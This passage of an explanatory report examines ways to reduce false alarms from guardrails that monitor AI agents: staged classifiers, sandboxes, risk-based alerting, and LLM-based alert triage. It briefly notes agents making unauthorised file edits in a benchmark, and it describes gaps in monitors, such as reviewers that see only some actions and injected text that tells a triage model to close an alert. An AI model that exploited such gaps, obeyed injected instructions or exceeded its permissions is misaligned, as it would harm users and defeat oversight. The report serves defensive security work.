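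Lan and colleagues warn against applying their escalation rates to live traffic. They also found the 1% crossing on the test data, so nobody could have chosen that threshold in advance. More generally, a first stage saves work only if it can clear most harmless items without also clearing attacks. In Anthropic's sample, auto mode's fast stage cleared 91.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The eBay gates had no setting close to that on their much harder data.

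### Sandboxes that make the prompt unnecessary

A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code's optional sandbox, which keeps commands away from most files and the network. An agent that can't reach anything valuable needs less supervision, so the developer can let it run commands without approving each one. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

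A reduction in prompts measures convenience, not how many dangerous actions the sandbox stopped. A sandbox enforces a boundary but doesn't check actions inside it, so an agent that may write to the project folder can still delete the wrong file there. The unauthorised file edits in AmPermBench were of this kind. OpenAI's Codex has a similar gap, because by default its automatic reviewer checks only requests that leave the workspace. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harmful actions in their tests would never have reached that reviewer.

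Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic says that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. A developer who has to adjust the sandbox every week may turn it off for the same reason people turn off a noisy guardrail.

For prompt injection, it is often most useful to limit what the agent can do after it reads a hostile document. Suppose half of the example company's tasks only summarise documents, and the company stops the agent from sending, buying or deleting anything during those tasks. It could then stop screening 500,000 outputs a day, which would cut false alarms from 9,999 to about 5,000. An injection could still distort a summary, but it couldn't make the agent forward the mailbox.

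This is a much safer way to reduce screening than exempting the ticketing system, which left the agent exposed to injected tickets while it still had all its powers. A company should decide what to leave unscreened based on how much damage a missed attack could do there, and treat the number of false alarms as a reason to look for such a boundary.

### Grouping alerts by accumulated risk

After a guardrail raises alerts, the company can still change how people review them. In risk-based alerting, which security teams have used since about 2018, software adds up the alerts for each computer or user and notifies an analyst only when the total is high enough. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each mean little, but all three on one computer in a day could indicate a break-in.

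Companies have reported large gains from risk-based alerting. One reduced its alerts by 80%, and another raised the share of alerts that were real from 7% to 33%. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) consider these reports anecdotal. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, they describe what they believe is the first systematic test, which used eight sets of labelled alerts, one from a company's live network and seven from simulated networks. They ranked the alerts by risk so that an analyst could start at the top and stop when time ran out.

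Ranking alerts by severity, the obvious method, gave an average AUC of 0.72. Combining five signals, with weights fitted on the other data sets, gave 0.92. The best single signal, the number of different rules that had fired for the same computer within an hour, gave 0.87. Counting all alerts, including repeats, was less reliable. Over a one-hour window, it ranked every real alert in one data set below every false one.

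The 0.92 average depends on hindsight, because the software scored each alert using alerts from both before and after it. With earlier alerts only, the average fell to 0.75, barely better than severity alone. An analyst who reviews the queue once a day can use later alerts, but a guardrail that has to decide before the agent's next step has only the earlier ones.

AUC also indicates little about the top of the queue, the only part a busy analyst reads. Real attacks made up between 1% and 98% of each of the eight sets, and in most of them the share was far higher than the example company's 0.8%.

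Grouping alerts by task could help the example company, but only if its false alarms cluster within tasks. With the heaviest clustering, an analyst could open about 500 tasks instead of 9,999 alerts, but if the false alarms were independent, there would still be about 9,100 tasks to open. Ranking the tasks by number of alerts would also risk putting an attack at the bottom of the list, because a single injected email may set off only one alert.

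### Automated triage

A company can also have a language model investigate each alert and pass on only the suspicious ones. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tested this on 1,247 alerts from a simulated four-day attack on a company network. The systems tested started each investigation with one alert and had to search the network's logs for evidence before closing or escalating it.

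Five common ways of organising the investigation missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Often the model searched for related activity, found nothing and treated that as evidence that the alert was harmless. When searches came back empty, four of the five closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking the model to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132.

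The researchers then built AIDA, in which one model proposes a decision, a second looks for reasons to reject it without following the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it, because analysts might never review a closed alert. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, so analysts would have had 82% fewer to read. It escalated only about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

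At those rates, AIDA would cut the example company's 10,079 daily alerts to about 195, of which 78 would be real. Precision would rise from 0.8% to 40%, and three analysts could read more than half the queue.

The benchmark gives little reason to expect that. Of its 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about failed web requests, and neither rule ever fired on harmless activity. A filter that escalated only alerts from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false positives, slightly better than AIDA on both counts. AIDA wasn't given this information, so its result is still a real improvement on the other five methods. But the benchmark provides almost no evidence about attacks that resemble ordinary activity. Only two alerts came from the stage in which the attacker gained higher privileges, arguably the stage an analyst most needs to know about.

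An injection could also manipulate the model that triages the alert, for example by instructing it to close the alert. Auto mode avoids this by keeping tool outputs away from its classifier, and Caper instructs its reviewer to treat everything in the report as evidence and follow no instructions in it. Neither approach fully suits triage of injection alerts, because the triage model needs the suspicious text as its main evidence and may follow instructions in that text even when told not to.

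Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how much an alert filter shrinks the queue at a fixed miss rate, testing it on alerts newer than those used to build it, and tracking whether its performance declines over time. The example company could do this by planting known injections in its traffic and counting how many the triage model closes. If the model closed one in five, analysts could see only 64 of the 80 injections that the guardrail flags each day, and effective recall would fall from 80% to 64% with the same detector and threshold.
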